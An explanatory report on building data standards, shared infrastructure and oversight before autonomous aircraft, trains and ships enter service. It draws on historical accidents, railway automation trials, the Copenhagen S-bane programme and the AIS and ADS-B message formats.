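# Building infrastructure and oversight before full autonomy in aviation, rail and shipping

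## Why the order of building matters

An autonomous transport system chooses its own control actions, under stated conditions, without human intervention. Engineers have run automated metros, uncrewed military aircraft and undersea vehicles for years. According to *Advancing autonomy in transport*, a study by a working group of the UK-based Institution of Engineering and Technology, these systems all operate in segregated or heavily controlled space. Moving them into ordinary traffic is harder because everyone else there has to be able to deal with them. Someone must decide how much of the surrounding equipment, rules and legal authority to put in place before that move.

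If an owner wanted to send a cargo ship to sea next month with nobody on board, nearby ships would need to know its identity, position and heading. They would also need some idea of what it would do when two courses cross, which officers might otherwise settle by radio. The port would need to be able to call someone who could stop the ship, and to know how the ship would behave if it lost its radio link in the channel. If the ship hit a fishing boat, investigators would need its sensor and command records, the legal right to take them, and the name of whoever is responsible for the voyage. Meeting the investigators' needs makes accountability possible, which here means being able to establish what happened, identify who was responsible and make them answer for it.

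The owner of an autonomous aircraft, train or ship can buy good sensors, but cannot alone supply most of what it depends on. It needs data standards, which are agreements on what a message contains and what each part means. It also needs digital infrastructure that many operators share, such as position broadcasts, radio links, signalling and traffic data services. Finally, it needs oversight institutions with legal power to license, inspect, investigate or stop operations. A country can have any one of these without the others. For example, a port may receive a position report that meets the data standard from a ship that no official has the power to detain.

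In the National Academies' *Transforming Transportation* (2026), members of the US Transportation Research Board write that AI and advanced automation depend on accurate and reliable digitalization, meaning the use of data and digital tools to manage and monitor transport systems. They also describe the pace of change and its effects on particular functions as uncertain. This uncertainty makes it harder to plan what to build.

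Autonomy comes in degrees. The same ship might sail with a crew that mostly watches, with an operator ashore who steers it by radio, or with nobody intervening between berths. Railways have a formal scale for this, the Grades of Automation, and the International Maritime Organization's 2026 MASS Code, so far non-mandatory, covers both remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. The degree of autonomy affects what has to be in place beforehand. A ship steered from shore depends heavily on its radio link, while a ship that picks its own course depends on its sensors and on a predefined fallback state, which it enters when it can no longer stay within its stated limits. The IET group points out that even a remotely steered ship needs some intelligence on board, because its radio link can fail.

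### Three orders of building

Governments can put the standards, systems and legal powers in place before any unsupervised voyage. They can build them alongside deployment, letting a ship sail on one quiet route under tight conditions and extending both the infrastructure and the permission as they gain experience. Or they can let operators proceed under the existing rules and build only after a serious accident. Few people recommend this last approach, but it tends to happen when nobody chooses an approach.

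Building infrastructure and oversight alongside uncrewed vehicles usually depends on keeping those vehicles apart from crewed ones. The IET group notes that the rail and defence sectors introduced uncrewed vehicles this way, but doubts that separation will be economically or socially acceptable for general use, except perhaps in remote and sparsely populated regions. Crewed and uncrewed vehicles of several generations eventually have to share the same water, track or air, so the infrastructure and oversight for sharing have to be built while the vehicles are still separate.

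### Armagh, 1889

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday-school excursion train stalled near the top of a long climb out of Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it, meaning to take the front part on and return for the rest. The train's vacuum brake worked only on vehicles connected to the engine, so uncoupling released it on the ten at the rear. Those vehicles ran back about a mile and a half and hit a passenger train that had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the excursion. The government inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, reported 78 dead and 260 injured. His report is transcribed on a family-history site, in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002). Later counts give 80 dead.

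Two existing precautions would have helped: an automatic brake, which applies itself when a train comes apart, and the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of line until the train ahead has left it. In a circular of August 1877, the Board of Trade, the ministry that inspected railways, had pressed the companies to settle on a suitable brake. A year later Hutchinson investigated another collision on the same company's line and pointed out that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out its simple vacuum brake. *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records the minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, confirming that the company was still using that brake eleven years later. The company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles of railway, according to Hansard for 15 July 1889. The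 Armagh branch had opened in 1864, before the Board required block working on new lines, and nobody had added it since.

The company was an extreme case of a general problem. On 18 June 1889, twelve years after the circular, Hicks Beach accepted figures in Parliament showing that 18 per cent of rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake (one that acts along the whole train) and another 22 per cent had brakes that fell short of the Board's conditions (Hansard). In Scotland, 40 per cent of vehicles had no continuous brake. Britain had inspectors, published investigations and brakes that worked, but the Board had no power to make a company adopt any particular brake, as Hicks Beach had told Parliament in May 1888 (Hansard).

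Hicks Beach dropped a first bill because some of its clauses drew too much opposition, then brought in a narrower one, which was in force by 30 August, eleven weeks after the collision. Section 1 of the Act, in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Board to order companies to adopt the block system, interlock points and signals, and use continuous, self-applying brakes on passenger trains, within a time limit. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* describes the Act as a watershed, because the railways had until then successfully argued that they should regulate their own operations. But in August 1890, according to Hansard, the Board had still not made its brake order against the company whose train had run away, though the company had promised to comply.

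### The Grand Canyon, 1956

The American gap was wider, covering standards and infrastructure as well as authority. At about 10:31 on 30 June 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon at about 21,000 feet, killing all 128 people aboard. According to FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account by the US aviation regulator, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both crews by about 10:13, with the same altitude and the same estimated time, 10:31, for crossing the same line on the map. Both aircraft were in uncontrolled airspace, where the rules did not require the controller to warn anyone, no long-range radar followed en-route traffic, and pilots were responsible for seeing each other.

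Here too, the warnings came years earlier. The same FAA history reports eighty mid-air collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955. Traffic had more than doubled since the war, while the civil aviation authority's budget had shrunk. Military and civilian officials could not agree on a common navigation system, and airlines put off buying equipment until they knew which standard would be adopted. The officials reached a compromise in August 1956, weeks after the crash.

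President Eisenhower had already appointed Edward Curtis in February 1956 to draw up a reform plan, and Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957. But it took several major air tragedies to make Congress act, according to *Air Law*, a note on the 1958 legislation in the *Michigan Law Review*. These included two collisions between military and civilian aircraft in the spring of 1958. According to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August, and the new agency began work on 31 December, 30 months after the Grand Canyon collision.

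In both countries, specialists had identified much of what was missing before the accident, and the deaths mainly made legislators more willing to act. This complicates the idea that people build late because they do not know what to build. But two famous disasters cannot show how often known gaps go unfixed until an accident, because cases where infrastructure was built in time are less likely to be remembered. Both cases also involved vehicles operated by people, so they apply to autonomy only by analogy.

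### The case for building first

The best-known statement of the underlying problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later everyone could see the harm, but the car was very hard to change. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that he attributed this rigidity to interdependence, because other technologies grow up around the first and changing one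 means changing many.

The order of building matters because of something close to what economists call path dependence, in which early choices determine which later choices are practical. If the first crewless ships use one operator's private message format, that format will be built into receivers, port software and staff training. Having to change all of these would then be a reason to keep the format, even if it is a poor one. It is far easier to agree on a format before the first ship sails than to replace one that a thousand ships use.

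Operators that add safety measures late have to pay for refitting. In 1889, 22 per cent of English rolling stock had substandard brakes, so companies would have to alter or replace equipment they had already bought. A 2026 article in Commercial UAV News, a drone trade outlet, argues that with today's automated vehicles, agencies that add safety and security measures after operations begin pay more and lose public trust. The article doesn't estimate the cost of refitting a fleet, so how much more they pay is still an open question.

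Supporters of building first can also argue that the ignorance Collingridge described is rarely total. Croy argues that most technologies fall between complete uncertainty and knowledge that comes too late, and that the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. A crewless ship looks more like the electric car, because collisions, lost radio contact and missing records are already familiar problems. Preparation for them can begin before crewless ships are in service, and much of it would help crewed ships in the meantime.

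### The case for waiting

Half of Collingridge's dilemma is an argument against building early. If nobody can foresee how people will use a technology, early builders have to guess, and path dependence makes a wrong guess hard to correct. One example is the US network of ground stations for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position. Its planners spaced the stations for coverage at 10,000 feet and above, which was sensible for the traffic they had. Drones mostly fly below 400 feet, and Commercial UAV News, drawing on data from the aviation regulator, reports that between 65 and 75 per cent of the country has no coverage at 500 feet or lower. It estimates that closing the gap would cost up to $4.5 billion and take 10 to 12 years. The article favours a rival approach, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the network does cover drone traffic poorly.

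John Brunner, a Liberal member of Parliament, objected to officials choosing equipment. In the debate on the 1889 bill (Hansard, 2 August), he argued that passengers and railwaymen would be safer in the long run if such choices were left to the people who understood them best. He had a point about expertise. In May 1890 Francis Channing, who had campaigned hard for automatic brakes, spoke of a "great divergence of opinion" about why brakes failed. Hansard's *Railway Brakes* shows that Hicks Beach doubted the value of an expert committee because its members would mostly be inventors, manufacturers or users with a favourite brake to defend. The Act partly met Brunner's objection by listing what a brake must do and leaving the design to the companies. But somebody still has to know which properties matter, and that knowledge may not exist for a machine that has never been in service.

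Collingridge's remedy was to keep options open and prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Croy replies that flexibility costs money and that nobody can estimate how much early on. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, so no one could have said how much to spend on flexibility. He adds that when a problem is pressing, a faster, less flexible route can be at least as reasonable.

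Safety can be such a pressing problem. The investigators of the Grand Canyon collision concluded that the pilots did not see each other in time, and listed the limits of human vision among the possible reasons. If a machine would keep a better lookout, waiting for a complete support system may allow accidents that the machine could have prevented. Neither Brunner nor Croy estimates the size of that loss, but the argument is serious, and people who favour caution tend to overlook it.

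### What would count as evidence

A small calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose crewed ships on some route have ten serious accidents a year, autonomous ships with the right infrastructure would have six, and the infrastructure takes three years to build. If building comes first, crewed ships sail for three more years. If building starts only after an accident, suppose that is at the end of year three. The table gives total accidents over six years, under two assumptions about autonomous ships that sail without the infrastructure.

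| Order of building | Eight accidents a year without infrastructure | Twelve accidents a year without infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Build first | 48 | 48 |
| Build alongside | 42 | 54 |
| Build after an accident | 48 | 72 |

The best order therefore depends largely on whether an autonomous ship without supporting infrastructure is safer than the crewed ship it replaces. If it is, building the infrastructure while these ships enter service is better than building it first, provided the infrastructure arrives on time. The history of the brake circular gives some reason to doubt that it will.

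An accident investigation supports building first if it traces the accident to a missing standard, system or legal power that officials had already identified, as at Armagh. The case would also be stronger if refitting equipment cost much more than installing it at the start, or if fleets that equipped early had lower accident rates than others in otherwise similar traffic. Accountability can be compared by how long investigators took to establish a cause and whether anyone then had to answer for it.

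The case against building infrastructure and oversight first would be stronger if operators bypassed or replaced early systems, or if committees had to rewrite standards after a few years of service. The best evidence for it would be autonomous vehicles that ran without the new infrastructure and still had fewer accidents than crewed ones, or a careful count of the accidents that delayed equipment would have prevented.

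A few years without a major accident prove little about safety, because the worst accidents are rare. For example, none of the eighty American mid-air collisions from 1950 through 1955 involved two large airliners.

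## Working out what each level of automation depends on

Preparing for an unsupervised vehicle requires knowing what it will rely on, and the simplest way to find out is to write a dependency list. For each of the human operator's tasks, the planner writes down what information the task needs, what will do it instead, and what happens if the replacement fails. The last entry often adds new dependencies. For example, if a remote driver takes over when a sensor fails, the list must also include a radio link, a control room and someone on shift, each of which can fail too.

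A planner who lists only what the driver does with the cab controls will miss other work, such as helping passengers board. On Copenhagen's S-bane, a suburban railway that already runs semi-automatically, the driver puts out a ramp for passengers in wheelchairs. According to *Fremtidens S-bane* (2025), a programme description from the Danish state railway company DSB, nobody will be on board to do this once the trains are driverless. DSB therefore has to close the gap between train and platform, which means rebuilding some platform edges.

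### Four grades, task by task

Railways have already divided up the driver's job, so they are a good place to learn the method. Their Grades of Automation run from GoA1, where a driver does nearly everything, to GoA4, where no staff are needed on board. The table follows EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), a specification from a users' group of European railways.

| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
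|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing speed and stop limits | Train protection | Train protection | Train protection | Train protection |
| Controlling speed and braking for stations | Driver, with advice | System | System | System |
| Starting the train | Driver | System, on the driver's command | System, on a command from the attendant or trackside | System |
| Doors | Driver or system | Driver or system | Attendant or system | System |
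| Checking that the track is clear | Driver | Driver | Detection system | Detection system |
| Emergencies and failures | Driver | Driver | Attendant can take over | System, with staff elsewhere |

At GoA2 the machine takes over speed and braking, so the train can look driverless to its passengers. The grades differ more when something goes wrong. If a GoA2 train lacks valid data about its schedule or the track ahead, automatic driving can switch off while the train is moving, because the driver can carry on driving. A GoA3 or GoA4 train has to stop. If a train runs too far past its stopping point, it stays there with its doors closed until the driver moves it or, at GoA3 and GoA4, until an attendant or operations staff give a command.

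GoA1 and GoA2 trains must still allow manual driving if the automatic driving system fails, but manual driving is optional at GoA3 and GoA4. A railway that leaves it out needs another way to clear a disabled train off the line.

EUG's members have agreed the requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2, and include the rest for information. One rule makes automatic driving disengage when an unprotected level crossing appears on the driver's display. EUG applies this rule even to GoA4, which has no driver. Another rule makes a GoA4 train stop whenever automatic driving is about to disengage. Together, the two rules would stop a driverless train at every unprotected crossing.

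### Why automatic driving sits on top of train protection

Automatic train protection, in the first row of the table, is the same in every grade. It brakes a train that is about to pass a stop point or exceed a speed limit, whether a person or a machine is driving. The common European standard for it is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Automatic train operation is a separate system that works the motors and brakes. Under EUG's specification, it can drive only where ETCS is guaranteeing safe movement. EUG doesn't class automatic train operation as safety-critical and assigns any safety requirement to other systems.

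Suppose the automatic driving software misjudges a gradient and approaches a stop point too fast. ETCS calculates its own braking limit, so it applies the brakes and the train loses only a few minutes. If one system both drove the train and enforced the limit, the same fault could cause the excess speed and disable the check on it. Engineers would also have to prove that all of the driving software was safe, including the parts that only save energy.

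The separation also lets engineers change the driving system without touching the protection system. In a 2025 Dutch trial, the test permits barred any change to the train's ETCS computer, so the engineers connected their equipment through adapters. A Czech project uses a similar layer between ETCS and its automation, as Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues explain in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*.

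Train protection therefore has to come first, and the slow installation of ETCS across Europe delays automatic driving too. But ETCS was not designed to detect obstacles, such as a person on the track. At GoA2 the driver watches for them. Without a driver, obstacle detection becomes a safety task that ETCS cannot back up, which makes it the hardest item on the list.

### Open lines and fenced ones

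The specification for GoA2 has been part of EU rules since 2023. For higher levels of automation on open lines, Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, adds two components: perception equipment, such as cameras and laser scanners, to replace the driver's observation, and an automatic processing module to respond to incidents.

Gurnik and colleagues add remote control and more precise positioning. ETCS locates a train mainly by counting wheel turns between beacons on the track, which may not be precise enough at GoA3 and GoA4. The Czech project therefore combines satellite positions with motion sensors. The automation needs the train's position to work out where on the line an obstacle is before it can set a stopping point. Remote control lets a person elsewhere move the train after a failure, if the radio link is fast and reliable enough.

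Metros avoided most of this by changing the track instead of the train. Fences keep people and animals out between stations, and platform doors or track sensors protect the platform edge. *Analyse af mulighederne for automatisk S-banedrift*, a study by the Danish transport ministry, dates the first driverless urban line to 1981 in Japan and the first in Europe to 1983 in Lille. In 1998, Line 14 in Paris showed that heavier metros could also run without drivers. When the ministry wrote the study, some years before 2018, it counted 48 automatic lines in 32 cities, split roughly equally between underground and above-ground. A metro can therefore reach GoA4 without a tunnel, but its operator must control what gets onto the track.

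Regional lines often lack that control. They carry both freight and passenger trains, much of their track has no barrier, and they cross some roads without gates or lights. Planners can fence the track or fit every train with obstacle detection. Fencing costs more as the track gets longer and detection costs more as the number of trains grows, so fencing tends to be cheaper on a short, busy line.

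### What the main-line trials found

Driving is the best-developed part of the technology. On a 19-kilometre line in Finland, an automatic train stopped from 100 km/h with a precision of 30 to 80 centimetres, according to Siemens Mobility's *Siemens Demonstrates the Nordic Region's First Automated Train Drive with ETCS* (2026). The run used GoA2 over ETCS, and Railway Gazette reports that a driver stayed in the cab. Siemens supplied the system and doesn't say how many stops it measured, but the result suggests that accurate stopping is no longer the main obstacle.

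Two other projects test equipment for GoA4. *D39.3* (Europe's Rail, 2025) describes a plan to run each scenario in the laboratory before trying it on the San Donato test ring in Bologna. In February and March 2026, engineers tested automatic driving, remote driving and obstacle detection there on a hybrid passenger train. FS Group, the Italian state railway company, calls the tests a functional validation but gives no detection ranges or stopping distances.

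The Czech test line, between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, is closer to ordinary conditions. It is a working regional line about 20 kilometres long, with ETCS and several unprotected crossings. Gurnik and colleagues turned more than 20 operating situations into test scenarios for a converted railcar called EDITA. They also planned to swap parts from different suppliers, to check that a railway would not have to buy everything from one company. Europe's Rail's *D46.1* (2026) presents this work as a continuation of a pilot on the same line in late 2023. That pilot integrated eight combinations of interchangeable equipment, and remote drivers took a train past an unprotected crossing. The new tests were due in early 2026, and Gurnik and colleagues describe their design but not their results.

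The Dutch trial has produced the most useful numbers. Between June and September 2025, the passenger operator NS ran a converted train without passengers between Hengelo and Enschede, which are 8 kilometres apart, and into the yards at each end. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) report in *D38.4* that the train made 49 GoA4 runs, covering about 392 kilometres in just under ten hours of driving. It kept to a timetable, coupled to other trains and shut down automatically at the end. A safety driver was on board throughout and had to step in several times, mostly in the early days.

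The main limit was how far ahead the equipment could detect a person. In tests with the train standing still, the stereo camera consistently detected people up to 50 metres away. A second set of sensors, which combined a laser scanner with a zoom camera, reached 70 metres, but the engineers relied on the stereo camera alone when the train was moving. Braakman and colleagues assumed one second of reaction time and braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. For a speed *v* in metres per second, the stopping distance in metres is then:

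*v* + *v*² ÷ 2.2

At 34 km/h the train needs just under 50 metres to stop, so this is the fastest it can go and still stop for a person it detects at that range. Sensors with a 70-metre range would raise that speed only to about 40 km/h. At 80 km/h the train needs 247 metres, and at the line's limit of 125 km/h the same formula gives about 583 metres. The engineers also wanted the train to stop 15 metres short of any obstacle, which would lower the 34 km/h maximum to about 28 km/h.

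A human driver at 125 km/h has the same brakes and needs a similar distance to stop. Drivers can usually see much further than 50 metres and can sound the horn, but on a curve or at night they may not see someone in time either. Fast trains therefore already depend on people staying off the track. Braakman and colleagues suggest adding detectors beside the line at level crossings and curves, so that shared infrastructure would do part of the obstacle detection.

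There is still little evidence that the equipment detects people reliably. The engineers drove towards a mannequin in a reflective vest on a yard track at least ten times, at 20 km/h in dry daylight, and report no missed obstacles. But at the 95 per cent confidence level, ten runs without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as one in four.

The trial also left out most failures, because Braakman and colleagues deliberately tested what they call the "happy flow", with no broken infrastructure, train faults or emergencies. They made two useful exceptions. The train braked and stayed where it was when the perception or positioning equipment failed, and remote drivers in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, could stop the train and then drive it on. The last column of the dependency list is otherwise mostly blank, and the engineers say the system is not ready for service.

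Several of the problems came from the infrastructure rather than the train, so another railway that bought the same train would face them too. No Dutch yard has ETCS, so the engineers had to adapt their system to ATB, the older national train protection system. The Netherlands had no trackside system for sending schedules to automatic trains, so NS built one. Maintenance work kept changing the track during the trial, so the team had to keep correcting its map data.

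### Copenhagen's S-bane, 2011 to 2040

Copenhagen's S-bane shows how these dependencies relate to each other on a large railway. It has about 170 kilometres of double track and 87 stations, and handles about 357,000 journeys each weekday. Denmark started with the signalling. According to Railway USA, it awarded a €252 million contract in 2011 for communications-based train control, a radio-based system that many metros use instead of ETCS. Railway Gazette reported that the first section opened in January 2016, when planners expected to finish in 2018. The last section opened on 25 September 2022, according to a status report to the Danish parliament.

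Denmark's spending on new signalling would have been worthwhile even if driverless trains had never arrived, which counters part of the case for waiting. Banedanmark, the state body that manages the track, explains in *About The Signalling Programme* that the old equipment had worn out and was a main cause of delays. In the year after the work finished, 96.4 per cent of passengers arrived on time.

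Planners only partly prepared the signalling for driverless trains. According to the ministry's study, they included features such as control-centre functions for automatic departures and connections for alarms from future trains. They left out fences, protection at platform edges, better train doors and an automatic emergency stop after a derailment. This split seems sensible, since the design of a control system is awkward to change late, while a fence can go up at any time before it is needed. Even with this preparation, the next step is expensive. Siemens is now upgrading the signalling to GoA4 under contracts worth about €270 million, according to Siemens Mobility's *Driverless train operations* (2024). That is more than the original contract, before adjusting for inflation, although it includes equipment for 226 new trains.

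DSB ordered those trains in February 2026, more than three years after the signalling was complete. Siemens Mobility's *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen* (2026) values the order at around €3 billion. Danielsen's *TRU Alm.del* (2025), the transport minister's answer to a parliamentary question, estimates the whole programme at 29.4 billion kroner. Only about 15 per cent of that, or 4.4 billion, pays for the switch to full automation, and the rest replaces ageing trains and upgrades existing infrastructure. Automation looks affordable in Copenhagen largely because DSB timed it with the purchase of a new fleet, and the costs would be different for a railway with newer trains.

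The next step is the work along the track, where DSB expects to need about 180 kilometres of fencing across the network, a third of it to keep out animals. DSB will start with the Ring line, which Transportministeriet's *Faktaark om automatisk drift på S-banen* describes as already a closed system. *Afgørelse om at opgradering af sikkerheden på fremtidens S-bane* (2026), a decision by the rail regulator Trafikstyrelsen, sets out what the line needs before driverless trains can run safely: an unbroken fence between stations, adjustments to some platform edges, an emergency stop button on every platform, and sensors that detect people or large objects on the track beside each platform. This work is scheduled for January 2028 to November 2029.

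DSB allows no driverless train on any section of the network until all construction work there is finished. Elsewhere, trains with and without drivers will share the tracks until the changeover is complete, so the signalling has to handle both. On 1 January 2027, DSB is due to take over traffic control and overall safety responsibility from Banedanmark, which will make a single organisation responsible for both trains and track about five years before the first driverless service.

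The opening date has slipped repeatedly. In April 2024 Siemens expected driverless trains to carry passengers on the Ring line by the end of 2030. A year later DSB gave the last quarter of 2031, and a December 2025 schedule (Trafikstyrelsen, 2025) gives 31 March 2032. The remaining lines should follow by 2040. If the March 2032 date holds, the first driverless service will begin about 21 years after the signalling contract. Until then, Copenhagen provides evidence about the order, cost and pace of the work, but not about whether it made anyone safer.

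### What has to exist beforehand

An item should be in place before the first unattended run if its absence could leave someone hurt or stranded with nobody there to help, or leave investigators without a record. Items that mainly save energy, time or labour can follow. This deadline applies to each section of line separately, as in Copenhagen, and can also depend on speed. Equipment that detects people at 50 metres might be good enough for a yard at 20 km/h years before it is good enough for a main line.

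The last column of the table applies this test to the tasks of a passenger train.

| What staff do now | Information needed | Replacement | If the replacement fails | When to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey speed limits and stop points | Train position, speed limit, distance to the stop point | Automatic train protection | Train brakes and waits | Before |
| Drive and stop at stations | Schedule, track map, grip of the rails | Automatic train operation | Protection limits the error; remote driver or recovery crew moves the train | Before |
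| Watch the track | People and objects on or near it | Fences and track sensors, or perception on the train | Train stops until the system recovers | Before, to suit the speed; longer range alongside |
| Work the doors and watch the platform edge | Train position, clear doorways, clear track | Automatic doors, with platform doors or track sensors | Train stays put; control room responds | Before |
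| Help passengers in wheelchairs | Height and width of the gap | Level boarding | Staff travel to the station | Before passengers board |
| Deal with faults and emergencies | Alarms, video, train data | Processing module, control room, remote driving | Staff travel to the train | Before |
| Tell investigators what happened | Commands, sensor data, alarms | Recorders on the train | Control centre's copy of selected data | Before |
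| Couple trains and prepare them for service | Train length, brake condition | Automatic coupling and start-up | Yard staff do the work | Alongside |
| Save energy and recover from delays | Live timetable, other trains' positions | Links to traffic management | Trains keep to the basic timetable | Alongside |

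## Agreeing data standards and identifying every vehicle

Many entries in a dependency list are information that only other vehicles can supply. A crewless ship needs the position and speed of every ferry nearby, so its designers have to know in advance how ferries will send them. If a ferry broadcasts its speed as 12, meaning metres per second, and the ship's software assumes knots, the software will record about half the ferry's real speed. An officer looking out of the window would probably notice the error, but the software will detect it only if someone has written a check for it.

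A data standard has to settle at least eight things before anyone builds a transmitter.

| Item | What to settle | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The number each vehicle uses and who issues it | Two vehicles share a number and merge into one track |
| Position reference | The model of the Earth, and the point on the vehicle | A long ship's bow is hundreds of metres from its reported position |
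| Time | The clock, and the moment of measurement | A receiver treats an old position as current |
| Units | Knots or metres per second, feet or metres | Speeds and heights are wrong by a constant factor |
| Update rate | How often each vehicle transmits | A fast vehicle moves too far between reports |
| Error bounds | How wrong a value may be, and how often | Nobody can calculate a safe distance |
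| Radio channel | Frequency, coding and how vehicles take turns | Vehicles drown each other out |
| Version | The edition of the standard in use | A receiver misreads a field whose meaning has changed |

Several international bodies write these standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the ADS-B message formats and gives each country a block of aircraft addresses to assign. At sea, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) decides which ships must carry equipment and what that equipment must do, while the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, defines the radio messages. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which brings together national chart-making offices, sets the format of electronic charts. None of these bodies can detain a ship or ground an aircraft, so national governments have to put the standards into law and enforce them.

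### One AIS position report

The Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, settles most of the eight items compactly. According to the US Coast Guard's field list, a large ship sends a position report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. Each report is 168 bits long, as much data as 21 characters of plain text. The table shows a report from an imaginary cargo ship in the Baltic.

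| Field | Bits | Value sent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | 6 | 1 | Position report |
| Repeat indicator | 2 | 0 | No station has relayed it |
| Radio identity (MMSI) | 30 | Nine-digit number | Which ship is transmitting |
| Navigational status | 4 | 0 | Under way using engine |
| Rate of turn | 8 | 0 | Not turning |
| Speed over ground | 10 | 123 | 12.3 knots |
| Position accuracy | 1 | 1 | Error of 10 metres or less |
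| Longitude | 28 | 9,000,000 | 15° east |
| Latitude | 27 | 33,300,000 | 55° 30′ north |
| Course over ground | 12 | 875 | Moving towards 87.5° |
| True heading | 9 | 84 | Bow points to 84° |
| Time stamp | 6 | 42 | 42 seconds past the minute |
| Special manoeuvre | 2 | 1 | None |
| Spare | 3 | 0 | Reserved for later use |
| Integrity monitoring | 1 | 1 | Receiver is checking its satellite signals |
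| Communication state | 19 | Varies | Helps ships take turns on the channel |

The position field records steps of about 19 centimetres, which is much finer than the position's actual accuracy. The single accuracy bit shows only whether the error exceeds 10 metres. At this speed the ship moves about 63 metres in 10 seconds, so a receiver has to project each position forward. The time stamp contains only seconds. The receiver adds the hour and minute from its own clock, so investigators need the receiver's log as well as the message.

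Every six minutes the ship also sends a longer message with its name, type, draught and destination. It includes the distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides, so until it arrives, a nearby machine can't calculate how far the hull extends from the reported point. The message also gives the edition of the standard in a two-bit field, which allows only four values, and the last is already assigned to all future editions.

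With this information a machine can work out whether two ships will collide. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the ships are closest after a time of:

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

Suppose a crewless ship is heading north at 12 knots. A ferry 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north is heading west at 9 knots. Relative to the crewless ship, the ferry is moving west at 9 knots and south at 12, so *t*, the time until they are closest, is 75 ÷ 225 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The distance between them will then be zero. But if the ferry's reported position is 5 kilometres too far east, the calculated closest distance is 2.2 nautical miles, and the software would not turn the ship.

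A receiving unit cannot check most of the data it receives. Under the radio specification in ITU (2010), a unit should transmit only after someone has programmed a radio identity into it, but it will also transmit if that identity is wrong. Crews set the navigational status by hand and may forget to change it. Some faults are visible because the time stamp field has special values for positions typed in by hand, positions estimated from speed and heading, and a positioning system that has stopped working. False satellite signals are harder to detect, since a satellite receiver that picks them up still calculates a position and may still mark it as accurate.

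The reports also lack information that would help other ships deal with an autonomous one. They give a ship's present course and speed but not its planned route. In the edition that the US Coast Guard lists, the navigational status and ship type fields have no value for a ship with nobody on board, although both have some values free for future use.

### How ADS-B differs

Aircraft with ADS-B Out, the sending half of the system, broadcast mainly on 1090 megahertz. Each message has 112 bits, including a 24-bit aircraft address, 56 bits of content and 24 bits for detecting transmission errors. Aircraft send position and velocity in separate messages, each about twice a second. The updates are this frequent because an airliner at 450 knots covers about 230 metres in one second. To save space, a position message contains only part of the latitude and longitude, and the receiver usually combines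 two messages to get the full position. Aircraft transmit at slightly random intervals rather than reserving time slots as ships do. If two messages overlap, the receiver waits for the next ones.

ADS-B describes position error much better than AIS does. Each aircraft sends one graded value for the radius it should be within and another for the probability that it is outside that radius. A machine can use these values to choose a safe distance.

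ADS-B messages have no signature either, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can report an aircraft that does not exist. Ground stations can check a reported position by comparing when several of them receive the same signal. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) points out that this needs a dense network of receivers, which does not exist at sea.

### False names, false positions and silent ships

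Each large ship has a permanent IMO number as well as its radio identity, and IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* lists the numbering scheme among its mandatory measures. The last digit is a checksum, so software can reject many typing errors and some invented numbers. But a ship using a scrapped tanker's number will pass this check. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) identified 46 scrapped tankers' numbers in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. Some ships also claim to be registered in a country that never registered them. The IMO secretariat has counted 529 of these, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, and 356 of them have no classification society, which would normally check a ship's construction and condition. Both counts include only detected cases.

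A ship can also transmit its own name with a false position. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably doing this, depending on how strictly they defined an anomaly. One tanker, the *Hyperion*, appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Switching off the transmitter would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat silence as a warning sign.

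In other cases the crew is the victim of jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so a receiver loses its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so it calculates a false one. The ship's AIS then broadcasts the false position to everyone else. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, considers these false broadcasts the critical problem, because an experienced crew can usually tell when its own position is wrong and navigate by radar or landmarks instead.

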